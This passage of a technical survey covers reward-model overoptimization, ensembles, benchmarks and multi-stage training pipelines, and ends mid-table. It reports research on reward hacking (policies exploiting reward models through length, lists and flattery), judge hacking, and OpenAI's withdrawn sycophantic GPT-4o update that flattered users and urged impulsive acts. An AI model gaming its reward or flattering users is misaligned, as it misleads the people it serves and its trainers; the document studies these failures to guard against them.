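Real training may never find a one-in-a-billion answer, because the policy has to write an answer before the reward model can score it. But each update makes answers with the rewarded features more common, so the next batch can include more extreme versions. A single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on answers that the current policy already writes, but repeated rounds can drift in the same way because each one samples from the updated policy.

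Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measured how close several methods came to the highest possible score at each KL, on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. These three training methods moved the policy further than their gains in score required, which exposed the reward model to more unfamiliar text than necessary. Best-of-n isn't a practical replacement for them, because it needed almost 10,000 draws to stay near the limit at the highest KL tested.

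A threshold filter is less affected by extreme errors in the reward model's scores, because it treats a greatly overrated answer the same as one that barely passes.

### Length, lists and flattery

Reward models often overrate answers for surface features such as length and formatting. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tracked several of these features during reinforcement learning:

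| Training goal | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | The share containing lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
| Good summaries | Length doubled, and so did a measure of how much text the summaries copied from the source |
| Factually consistent summaries | Summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers |

The preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning made this difference much larger. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the preference for them is harder to explain. The shorter summaries may score well on consistency because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

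In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues suggest a general reason for these biases. A single score compresses many aspects of quality and tends to preserve the easily recognised features. Adding length or formatting is also easier for the policy than improving its reasoning.

Selection can favour the same features without any further training. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the top rank to a long, step-by-step one that got 50 because it halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's.

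Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, is harder to detect because users may like the result. If labelers also prefer flattery, more labels of the same kind won't correct the bias.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o and quickly withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

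OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

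The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and went ahead with the release. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

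This account is the company's early assessment. It doesn't include an experiment that removes the new reward signal and keeps the other changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It does show that a second measure of quality protects against overoptimization only if it doesn't share the reward's bias. In this case, the ratings used in training and the user test before release both depended on what users liked in the moment.

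### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty acted much like early stopping, which can prevent the later decline in the gold score but doesn't raise its peak. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also hurt performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With a single reward model, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization in PPO, and the final policy was significantly worse as a result, because the penalty discourages changes that improve the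 answers as well as changes that exploit the reward model.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their errors differ. The table shows two answers scored by five reward models, one of which gives answer B far too high a score.

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
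| Answer B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

B still ranks higher by the mean, but A ranks higher under the other two rules. Taking the minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. Subtracting part of the variance penalizes answers on which the models disagree.

The scores must be on a comparable scale before developers combine them this way. Each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

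Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, neither of the cautious rules led to overoptimization, but averaging the five scores did when some labels were reversed. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy labels. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty to prevent it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, one twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it caused no notable loss of performance.

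Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They compared two kinds of five-model ensemble. In the first, all the reward models started from the same pretrained language model. In the second, each started from a language model pretrained with a different random seed. The second kind was more varied and worked better. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the second kind beat the starting policy in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% with the first kind and 85.3% with single reward models.

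Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate reinforcement learning policies with stronger and weaker KL penalties. Weaker penalties let the policies earn more reward in training, but a larger reward model sometimes gave those policies lower scores. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Scores from a language-model judge that had not been trained on the same preferences showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did. Policies trained with ensembles also produced the lists and the longer summaries, because all the ensemble members overrated them.

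The theory fits both sets of results. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of reward models grows, a policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy that training on their long-run average would produce. Averaging therefore cancels independent errors but not errors that all the models share. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random in their experiment, which may have favoured ensembles, whereas a preference for length is a shared error.

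Training an ensemble doesn't have to take several times the compute of training one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three heads, each with its own score. PPO with this model reached about the same gold score as PPO with an ensemble of three complete models. But because the heads share a body, they rely on much of the same learning, so this design seems unlikely to remove biases they have in common.

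### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach lowers the score of answers that look unlike the ones a reward model can judge reliably. The selection rule of Yu and colleagues subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = score − λ · (prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. Its predictions are accurate for similar answers and worse for unusual ones. Training the network takes no labels, and computing the penalty costs about as much as running the reward model again.

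Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
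| Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and beat the reward model at its best n. On the other two tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose scores made the results worse overall.

Some of the improvement may come from answer format. The laundry answer, which fell from first to 996th place under the penalty, was wrong but also lacked the required final line. In another example, the new first choice was correct and had that line. The penalty can also demote an excellent answer because it is unusual, and miss a fault because it is common. The method is promising where typical answers are often right, but it has not yet been shown to find rare good ones.

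More powerful predictors did slightly worse because they also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers. In one experiment, final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the predictor was trained to predict the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% when it was trained to predict the outputs of a random network.

### Limiting the number of draws

Developers can also avoid overoptimization in best-of-n by drawing fewer answers. Gui and colleagues choose a limit on the number of answers using half of the labelled prompts and test it on the other half. In the six code-generation cases where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, the limit improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was only 0.9 points, because most needed no limit.

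A softer rule that doesn't always choose the top-ranked answer did almost as well, so the choice of method matters little. If two draws give worse results than one, the limit should be one, which means not using that reward model for the task. The method needs answers labelled as correct or incorrect, and it can't show whether more than 32 draws would be safe.

### Retraining on new answers

The remedies so far leave the reward model's mistakes in place. Developers can correct some of them by collecting fresh human comparisons of the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Dividing the same total distance into k rounds then raises the gold score by

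β · d · log k.

The gold score is β · d at the distance where a single round would peak, so four rounds would make it about 2.4 times as high there. This figure is an optimistic calculation rather than a measurement, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds are too short.

Developers can also search for a reward model's mistakes directly. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that looks for good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. For the first kind, a policy trained to write preferred answers proposes likely next tokens, and the search picks those the reward model scores lowest. For the second, a policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the search picks those the reward model scores highest. A term in the search keeps the text fluent.

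If the reward model ranks one of these new answers on the wrong side of the original pair, the method adds a corrected pair to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for 5% of the original pairs. This enlarged each dataset by about 10%, because a pair can yield both a good and a bad variant. They then trained a new reward model from scratch.

The new reward models were more robust on average when the researchers added padding, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse when harmful words were in capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had only 512 test pairs, so both differences could be due to chance. A language-model judge rated policies optimized against the new reward models with best-of-n, PPO and DPO as about as harmless as before or slightly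 more so.

The search can't find every mistake, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that it makes a reward model robust in general. In their experiments, people didn't label the new answers, so a good answer that the search turned into a bad one could enter the data with the wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang also didn't measure how a gold score changed with further optimization, so the results don't show whether REFORM delays the point at which true quality starts to fall.

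## How can a reward model be tested for each use?

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model scores the better answer higher. High accuracy is good evidence that a reward model can pick the best of several answers, but weaker evidence that it will work well in reinforcement learning. Accuracy doesn't show whether filtering outputs by a fixed minimum score will work.

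### Accuracy benchmarks

*RewardBench*, an early benchmark from the research institute Ai2, has one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt. A reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gets 50%. Because the test compares scores only within a prompt, it can't detect arbitrary shifts in scores between prompts.

The best reward models score close to the maximum on some of the older tests. RM-Bench, for example, varies the style and length of answers to check whether this misleads the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench scores in which the best model averages 96.0%.

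Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original benchmark. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. This format alone could explain much of the drop, because a model that scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

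| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They help with a request that the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
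| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but the prompt has several right answers |

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8, "indigo" 2.4 and "pink" 1.0. It does well on both parts of the test because every right answer outscores the wrong one, and the gap between the lowest right answer and the wrong one (1.4) is larger than the spread among the right answers (0.6). If "red" scored 5.0 instead, the spread would be 2.6 and the model would fail the second part. Reinforcement learning on those scores would push the policy to output "red" almost every time.

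The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. In Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, leads with 84.1. It was still among the strongest models in *Skill-RM*'s June 2026 comparison, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics and scored 82.3.

Published scores are not always comparable, because some papers leave out part of the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops Ties, which doesn't fit its setup. The last column below shows how dropping Ties would change three of the scores from 2025.

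| Model | All six domains | Ties | Average without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 | 84.7 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a generative judge | 82.1 | 90.1 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 | 77.1 |

The gap between the last two models shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.4. Small differences within a domain also mean little. *BiArbiter* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter scorer that reached 44.4% on precise instruction following, compared with 41.9% for Claude Opus 4, a difference of four prompts out of 160.

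### Predicting best-of-16 and PPO results

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how useful a reward model is for selection. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then chose the answer it rated highest for each prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. Factuality scores were the most predictive, and math scores predicted performance on mathematics and code well.

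Malik and colleagues deliberately used a weak policy in this experiment. They also tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for the policies that developers use today.

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO on the same policy with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

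| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's lineage, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but with poor benchmark scores | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

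In the first row, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference to the PPO results. Training with the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and training with the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark still identified very poor reward models, including some that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels.

The last row shows how much the choice of test matters. Its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices in best-of-16, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. The two lineages, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, started from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. One of the three reward models had trained on the same preference data as the successful ones, so a mismatch in prompts can't explain its poor result. The gap also remained when Malik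 and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325.

In a separate test, reward models slightly favoured answers from their own base model or its relatives. This preference may explain why lineage matters, by pulling the policy toward another model's habits, but nobody has tested that explanation here. The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models and one policy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

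Other accuracy benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because the same three reward models also did well on them. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe (its data and training settings) to their own model. Downloading the finished reward model is safer for best-of-n.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be of little use in reinforcement learning, if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy writes to a prompt:

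Var(r) = average of ( r(x, y) − mean score )² over answers y from the policy.

Suppose a policy writes one of three answers, good, fair or bad, each with probability 1/3. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another spaces their scores widely but ranks the bad answer above the fair one.

| | True quality | Accurate, flat model | Less accurate, spread-out model |
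|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Fair answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Bad answer | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.19 |

Relative to the mean score, the flat model's advantages are 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and the spread-out model's are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. If the policy can adjust each answer separately, a small first step of size η changes the average true quality by

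η · Σ π(y)² · advantage(y) · ( quality(y) − mean quality ).

This comes to 0.0011 · η for the flat model and 0.044 · η for the spread-out one. The spread-out model is less accurate but improves the policy 40 times as fast at first, because its mistake about the fair answer matters less than the much higher score it gives the good one.

Razin and colleagues prove a general limit for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

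(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long, and the actual time can be longer. The minimum applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score.

With a KL penalty, more training may not help. If the KL coefficient is 0.1, the RL optimum for the flat reward model makes the good answer only e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as likely as the bad one.

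Multiplying the flat model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the example, because the scores there contain no noise. In practice, the policy learns from a limited sample of answers, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the sampling noise. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, and preliminary tests with larger scales didn't change the pattern. They say their conclusions also hold for GRPO, even though it rescales scores automatically.

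The variance of the rewards depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate excellent answers from terrible ones, but if a policy writes only mediocre answers, they may all get about the same score. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and be almost useless for another.

### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgment. Some of the reward models were trained on pairs of the policy's own answers, and others on answers from a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order.

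| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flat model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage was temporary, since policies trained with imperfect models stop improving sooner and can get worse because of overoptimization.

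After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one designed to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

The experiment also shows why developers should test a reward model on their own policy's answers. The reward model trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate of the trained models on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's answers. Policies trained with reward models of this kind learned poorly and tended to overoptimize.

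Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Training with the reward model that had the largest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. Higher variance helps only if the reward model also tends to score better answers higher.

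Developers also shouldn't simply train for larger gaps between scores. In *BiArbiter*, training that widened the gaps lowered the score on Ties from 87.2 to 78.8, so it must have widened some gaps between equally good answers.

### Why best-of-n doesn't need the spread

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so small gaps between them don't affect which answer it picks. In the example with three answers, best-of-2 with the flat model returns answers with an average true quality of 0.72. With the spread-out model the average is 0.61, because that model scores the bad answer above the fair one. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better in best-of-n than one that ranks every answer correctly.

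The flat model is also a poor choice for a threshold filter. A minimum score of 0.505 would pass only the good answer, but if another prompt's scores were all 0.02 higher, all three of its answers would pass. A filter works only if the gap between good and bad answers is large compared with the arbitrary shifts between prompts.

### Which offline measures predicted human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the first benchmark checked against human opinions of the trained policies. One part of PPE contains 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that an automatic check marked correct or incorrect.

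To find out which measures matter, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the reward model's top choice, as the preferred answer, with a lower-ranked one, as the rejected answer, and trained a copy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes.

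The best policy reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting policy. Four of the nine policies ended between 1172 and 1176, so training with those reward models, including the very large Nemotron, brought no measurable benefit. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different model family than the policy but raised the score to 1204, so a reward model can still improve a policy from another family, at least with DPO.

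Accuracy on the human choices predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for categories such as mathematics, coding and hard prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

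Some plausible measures were poor predictors of the votes. How accurately a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no relation to the votes. Among these strong reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

With nine reward models, the true value of a measured correlation of 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and categories, so the best result would probably be weaker if the experiment were repeated. They used one policy and trained it with DPO on a fixed set of answers, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model than PPO would.

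PPE also measures how well scores separate correct from incorrect answers, but it first rescales each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. This removes differences between prompts that could make a fixed minimum score unreliable, so a good result doesn't show that a filter that uses one will work.

### Newer tests

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to make accuracy a better predictor by ignoring mistakes that should do little harm. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 1.5 on average, and the reward model gives a rejected answer 0.9 and the preferred one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but both answers score below the policy's average, so training won't normally make the rejected one more likely. "Harm-aware" accuracy therefore counts an error only if a rejected answer scores at least as high as both the preferred answer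 and the policy's average.

Some reward model errors can help training. If a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, an accurate reward can first make it write mediocre answers more often, and it may keep doing so for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives those answers a very low score can move the policy directly toward the excellent ones. The same effect can make partial credit harmful. When prompts had two constraints and each earned half the reward, a policy sometimes learned to satisfy only the easier one.

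Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. These results suggest that neither measure is a reliable way to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning without running any.

Two other benchmarks report better predictions in narrower settings. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative judges and compares ordinary accuracy with a score that also depends on the judge's written reasons. On one dataset, accuracy correlated with RLHF results at 0.37 and the other score at 0.95. The judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It reports higher correlations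 with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve.

### What to measure for each use

A general benchmark can rule out poor reward models with little effort. Developers then need to test the remaining models on their own prompts and their own policy's answers. For reinforcement learning, a short trial run is still the most reliable test, provided that something other than the reward model judges the result. For selection, accuracy matters most among the top-ranked answers, which Gui and colleagues' tail calibration measures. For filtering, developers have to measure precision and the false positive rate at the cutoff they plan to use.

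| Use | What to measure | Answers to test on | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Spread of scores within each prompt, on a common scale; accuracy; true quality after a short trial run | The starting policy's answers to the training prompts | Nearly equal scores; a reward model from another lineage or trained on different prompts |
| Best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning | True quality of the top-ranked answers, for every n up to the planned number | Many answers per prompt from the policy that will write the candidates | Quality falls as n grows, or is no better than with random selection |
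| Threshold filter | Precision, recall and false positive rate at the chosen cutoff | Labelled answers from the deployed policy, including retries | Error rates that differ widely between types of prompt |

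## What happens when the three uses are combined in one system?

Large language models usually go through several training stages that use scores, and many also have a filter once deployed. These uses work best together when they rely on different scorers. If a policy trains against a scorer and the same scorer then filters its answers, the filter adds little, because training has already removed most of the bad answers it would catch.

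### DeepSeek-R1

The reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) went through rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The table lists what scored the answers at each stage and the model's results in percent after that stage. AIME is a mathematics competition, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and AlpacaEval 2.0 has a language model judge answers to general requests.

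| Stage | What scored the answers | AIME | Aider-Polyglot | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on thousands of readable solutions | No reward | 59.0 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| RL on reasoning problems | Programs that checked the answer, format and language | 74.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Programs, or a language model that compared the answer with a known one | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
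| RL on all kinds of prompts | Programs for reasoning, reward models for the rest | 79.8 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many answers from the policy and kept the correct ones. According to Lambert, the resulting dataset had about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them general requests rather than reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the improvement in code editing and general requests to the added data for those tasks, so the table doesn't show how much selecting correct answers contributed.

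DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences or safety labels only in the final stage. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek dropped pairs with a small average difference. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

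DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that such rewards were feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning skills solid.

The AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the last stage. Part of this gain may come from two language models favoring qualities that people don't, since one supplied the preferences behind the reward and the other judged the test.

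DeepSeek also adds a separate risk control system at deployment. The company rates the model's safety as moderate on its own and superior with that system.

### One judge for selecting data and giving rewards

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes safety training for the company's o-series reasoning models that uses the same judge twice:

1. OpenAI adds the relevant safety rules to a prompt, and a model writes its reasoning and an answer that refer to them.
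2. A judge with access to the rules scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and runs SFT on the remaining examples, so the policy learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning continues the training, with the same judge providing a reward.

If the reward model misses one kind of dangerous advice, that advice gets into the SFT data, so the policy already writes it when reinforcement learning starts, and the reward model then rewards it. The opposite mistake also compounds. If the reward model wrongly rejects a kind of good answer, the SFT data will lack it, and the policy will rarely write one for reinforcement learning to reward.

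The resulting model, o1, did better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models on a range of safety tests, with fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. Because these tests compare finished models, they don't show whether a different judge in one of the stages would have worked better.

### Specialists merged into one model

In 2026, several laboratories began training separate specialist models and merging them at the end, because improving one skill in a single model often makes another worse. Lambert identifies Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) as the first to document the modern form of this process.

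The specialists start from a shared SFT model, and each then gets further SFT and reinforcement learning in its own domain. A final model, the student, learns from them by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the type of prompt determines which specialist serves as the teacher. The teacher reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

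KL(π ‖ π_T),

where π is the student and π_T the teacher.

The number of specialists varies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, including specialists in human preference, safety and knowing when not to answer.

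Training separate specialists lets developers use a different scorer for each domain without merging the scores into one reward. Llama 2, by contrast, was trained on a single reward that merged scores from separate reward models. Developers can also test each specialist before merging it into the final model. During distillation, Motif 3's verifier rewards are switched off, and Solar Open 2 is trained only to minimize its distance from the teacher.

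The reward models' errors can still reach the student. If a teacher has reached the RL optimum for its reward model, reducing the student's distance to the teacher is the same as maximizing the teacher's reward with a KL penalty. That reward includes any given to bad answers that the reward model overrates. Real teachers only approximate the optimum, but a student that copies a teacher closely will also copy what the teacher learned from its reward model's mistakes.

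Distillation copies the teachers closely. In *MOPD* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter student closed 91–95% of the gap to its teachers in every domain. It also beat four alternatives, including reinforcement learning on all domains at once and averaging the specialists' weights. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) studies an option that takes less compute and resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the student trains on the teachers' recorded successful answers. This avoids generating new answers during training, but the student sees only situations the teachers got into and may not learn to recover from its own mistakes.

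*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) distills more than ten specialist models and drops scalar reward models. For requests whose answers no program can check, the policy acts as a generative judge with a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and writing together. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human labels. Because judging and writing use the same weights, a gap in the model's knowledge is likely to affect both.

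DeepSeek used the same recipe of SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation for its next release. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the improvement to a larger and more varied set of tasks with verifiable rewards.

### Reusing a scorer as a filter

A filter can lose its value after training. Suppose a policy gives bad answers 30% of the time. A filter catches 90% of them and passes every good answer, and the policy regenerates whatever the filter rejects. Out of 100 drafts, 70 good and 3 bad ones pass, so 3/73, or about 4.1%, of delivered answers are bad.

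The developers then train the policy by reinforcement learning against the filter's scorer. Now only 5% of its answers are bad, but the scorer misses four fifths of those.

| | Bad drafts | Share of bad drafts caught | Bad answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy with the filter | 30% | 90% | 4.1% |
| Trained policy without a filter | 5% | | 5.0% |
| Trained policy with the same filter | 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
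| Trained policy with an independent filter | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

Training and filtering each work well, but combining them barely improves on filtering alone. The main benefit is fewer retries, since 99% of drafts pass the filter instead of 73%.

This can happen even if the policy doesn't learn to exploit the scorer. If training only removed every answer that the scorer rejects, 4.1% of the remaining answers would be bad, and the scorer would catch none of them. If the policy also learns to write more of the bad answers that the scorer accepts, the combined system can do worse than the original policy with the filter.

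The 0.5% figure depends on the independent filter still catching 90% of the bad answers. These answers have already passed one scorer, so they may be harder for any scorer to catch. If the independent filter caught only half of them, 2.6% of delivered answers would be bad.

### How training changes the scorer's error rate

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how often a judge accepts wrong answers before and after a policy trains against it. Small policies solved school mathematics problems, and language models judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Before training, Wang set each cutoff so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters, trained by GRPO without a KL penalty.

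| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
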